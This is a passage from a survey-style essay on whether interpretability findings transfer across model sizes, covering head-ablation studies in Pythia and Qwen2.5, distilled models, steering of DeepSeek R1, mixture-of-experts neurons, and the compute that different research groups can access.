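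*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same thing for heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. In copies of Pythia-14M trained from different random seeds, the ability developed in much the same way, but the important heads were in different layers. A mechanism's location may therefore differ no more between a small and a large model than between two copies of the small one. Comparisons across sizes need a baseline for the variation between seeds, much as comparisons of directions need Varshney's noise floor. Most studies don't have one because developers rarely publish several seeds of the same model.

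In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) ran three tests on six models from two families, Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In the first, the model reads a sentence such as "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" and should continue with Mary. The second tests whether it can continue a repeated random sequence, and the third tests its recall of simple facts. Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The table shows how many heads this took. The fact-recall results use only facts that all three models in a family knew.

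| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The two families differ from each other much more than models of different sizes within each family do. Venkatesh attributes this difference to the way Qwen2.5 shares keys and values among groups of heads, which forces information through fewer channels. Most recent large models also share keys and values, so their circuits could be easier to study than expected for their size.

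However, the removals aren't equivalent across model families. In Qwen2.5-7B, 28 heads share four sets of keys and values, so one removal affects seven heads, whereas in Pythia it affects one. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for names and facts are in the first layer, which every later layer depends on, so removing them may garble the text for the whole model rather than break only one circuit. Venkatesh's control removed a random head from a middle layer, so it can't rule this out. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the families differ in training data and in how they split text into tokens.

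The comparison within the Qwen family is more useful for deciding whether to trust a small model. Removing all the attention heads in the first layer cut factual recall by 36% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 97% in the 1.5-billion one and 93% in the 7-billion one. The middle model would have been a good guide to the largest, but the smallest would have misled researchers, who could not have discovered this by studying it alone.

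Broader patterns have transferred better between model sizes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested whether automatically written descriptions of SAE features stay accurate across languages, scripts and rewordings. The main results in Gemma 3 27B also appeared in the 1- and 12-billion-parameter versions, and their general structure held in Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from a different team. *CircuitSteer* used all the same settings on Qwen3.5-27B as on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the method still reduced toxic output smoothly as its strength increased.

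Results that change with model size can also reflect the method more than the model. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) groups tokens by how sensitive the parts of a model are to them. In larger models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, it found fewer groups than in Pythia-14M, and most of them had already appeared in the smaller model. The clustering worked less well on the larger models, so the lower count doesn't show that they represent fewer patterns. In *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), a technique that uses a model's activations to add words to its vocabulary worked better as Qwen3.5 models grew from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. The 4-billion model was an exception, probably because it tends to write out its reasoning, which interferes with the technique.

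Results on hallucination, meaning confident false answers, are more discouraging. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Probes could detect signs of hallucination in the activations, but steering along the same directions corrected none of the answers. The paper cites its result for Pythia-6.9B as evidence that it is unsafe to extrapolate even from one large model to another.

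None of these comparisons includes a model above 27 billion parameters. Venkatesh describes one earlier study, by Lieberum and colleagues (2023), of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind never released. The standard techniques for finding circuits worked, but the team only partly understood the role of the components it found. Locating the parts of a mechanism may therefore scale to larger models more easily than explaining what they do.

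### Distilled models and their teachers

*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) tested whether a distilled model can stand in for the larger model it was trained to match, using GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and DistilGPT-2, which has six. DistilGPT-2 started with copies of every other layer of GPT-2 and was then trained to match GPT-2's predictions.

On sentences like the one about Mary and John, GPT-2 picked the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so DistilGPT-2 tended to pick the wrong name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, but did not test, that it tends to pick the name that occurs more often, which in these sentences is always the wrong one. GPT-2 relies on heads that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. No head in DistilGPT-2 did this, not even those with similar-looking attention patterns.

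The student did much better on the task about years, with 87.3% accuracy against GPT-2's 94.0%. One head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 compares the two years, and a head in the fifth layer of DistilGPT-2 behaves almost identically, with a correlation of 0.945 between them. Faumi and Sumanathilaka interpret this as the student moving the mechanism into its shorter stack of layers. A simpler explanation may be that the head was copied from GPT-2 along with its layer and changed little in training, since it has the same number within its layer in both models.

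The difference between the two tasks was hard to predict from overall measures. DistilGPT-2 predicted ordinary text somewhat worse than GPT-2, with a perplexity 52% higher on a set of short stories, but it still wrote fluently. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) argues more generally that a student model can reproduce its teacher's predictions with different internal mechanisms, and may then fail in different situations.

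Most of the distilled models that people use today are even less like their teachers. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on text that R1 generated. None of its weights come from R1, a mixture-of-experts model more than 80 times as large. The SAEs that Fudan's team published for the distilled model are good evidence about how a small model reasons, but they tell us little about R1 until someone finds the same features there.

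Student models can still pick up behaviour from the teacher models whose output they are trained on. A post on the interpretability researcher Conmy's page on the forum LessWrong describes an experiment in which a base model trained this way acquired some of its teacher's traits, such as displaying negative emotion. The student may be convenient for studying where a trait comes from, but the same internal features may not produce the trait in both models.

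Developers could also train students to resemble their teachers internally. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student when its components behave like the matching components of the teacher's circuit. The resulting students performed better than ones trained on the teacher's outputs alone, and their mechanisms were closer to the teacher's. But this approach helps researchers without large machines only after someone else has found the circuit in the large model.

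### Behaviours that small models lack

A researcher can't study a mechanism in a model that doesn't have it. In Venkatesh's tests, Pythia-160M had no measurable ability to continue repeated sequences, while Pythia-1.4B did. The three Pythia models tested, from smallest to largest, recalled 91, 265 and 357 of 493 facts. A researcher studying how models recall obscure facts therefore needs a fairly large model to have enough examples.

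*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) raises the broader concern that large models have abilities that smaller versions lack, and that techniques developed on small models may not transfer to frontier systems. Epoch AI's estimate partly addresses this concern. Abilities that need a huge model one year often appear the next year in a model that runs on a single GPU, as the scores of o1 and EXAONE show. Much research on these abilities can wait until then, but research on the risks of a model that millions of people already use can't, because the model will have been in use for months before a small one has the same ability.

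DeepSeek R1, a large model, responded to steering in two ways that Goodfire hadn't seen in models without reasoning training. First, when Goodfire steered R1 from the first token of its reasoning, as it usually does with other models, the steering had no useful effect. It worked only after R1 had written a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Goodfire suspects that R1 treats this opening as part of the prompt, since more than 95% of its English reasoning begins with "Okay,". Second, when Goodfire steered some features too strongly, R1 returned to its original behaviour before its text became incoherent, whereas other models become fixated on the feature.

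Training seems a likelier cause than size, and Goodfire attributes the second effect to reasoning models learning to notice when they are confused. A student with one GPU could test this by repeating the steering experiment on a small reasoning model. If the small model behaves like R1, researchers could reasonably use it to study the effect. If it doesn't, the result won't show whether size or some other difference between the models is responsible.

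### Whether mixture-of-experts models need their own methods

Nearly all the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, while most of the small ones in the studies above are dense. Methods that read or change the residual stream work on both kinds. For example, the SAEs for R1 and the lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5 needed no special treatment of the experts.

Patching is harder because, as Barez and colleagues explain, patching an activation in one layer can make the routers in later layers pick different experts. The output then changes partly because of the information in the patch and partly because different weights processed the token. A researcher could separate the two effects by running the patch once normally and once with the routers forced to repeat their original choices, but the second run requires software that can control the routers. The number of components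 to search also grows with the number of experts.

The experts may also make some work easier. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared neurons in mixture-of-experts and dense models. A neuron in a dense model often responds to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers train SAEs. For 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, they trained probes that could use only a limited number of neurons. In the mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often identified a concept nearly as well as 64 did, while a single neuron in the dense models did much worse.

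The gap grew as the router picked a smaller share of the experts. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, had a smaller advantage than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. By that trend, the neurons in Ergo, which uses about 3%, should be even cleaner, though none of the 12 models in the study is that size. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, beat a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same developer, so the total number of parameters doesn't explain the difference.

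The test favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues report the best probe from any expert in any layer, and a model with many experts per layer has many more chances of containing a good neuron than a dense model with one MLP per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so, as they acknowledge, the router had already done some of the sorting. Both are real properties of these models that researchers can exploit, but they mean that the average neuron may not be as clean as the best one.

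Herbst and colleagues also tried describing whole experts instead of neurons. One language model labelled each of several hundred experts, based on the texts where the expert contributed most, and another checked whether the label predicted the expert's activity on new text. The experts specialised in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. This method requires no SAE. If Ergo has about 60 layers with 256 experts each, it would need about 15,000 labels, compared with 131,072 for one SAE on one layer. But the labels are much coarser, so a researcher looking for a particular fact or intention would probably still want an SAE.

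People without a large machine can study the mixture-of-experts design in small models. OLMoE takes about 14 GB of memory at 16 bits, and gpt-oss-20b runs on a consumer graphics card. But these models can't show how hundreds of experts per layer divide the work in a model with a trillion parameters.

### Who can ask which questions

A student with one 24 GB GPU can work on the 26 models on Neuronpedia's list that have fewer than 10 billion parameters, mostly without quantising them. They can find circuits, test new methods where the answer is known, compare random seeds, and train an SAE for a layer of a small model. Published SAEs spare them much of the heavy computation. They usually can't check whether a result holds in the models that companies deploy. For that, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points to shared services such as NDIF and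 its European counterpart, but NDIF requires a US connection and offers few large models.

A university group with a node of eight 80 GB GPUs has twice as many GPUs as the typical project in the surveys. It could run Llama 3.1 70B at full precision and repeat a small-model analysis at 70 billion parameters, which the studies above did not do. Questions that need SAEs or transcoders for every layer are much harder to answer. Barez and colleagues mention thousands of GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter model, while Goodfire spent about 480 collecting activations from one layer of a trillion-parameter model. The choice of method can therefore affect the GPU-hours needed more than the size of the model does.

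A funded company can train tools for the largest models, but outsiders who use those tools are limited by the company's choice of training data. Goodfire trained its two R1 SAEs on reasoning and mathematics. A researcher studying how R1 handles Swahili or why it refuses some requests may find few useful features in either SAE, and training another would require a machine that can run R1.
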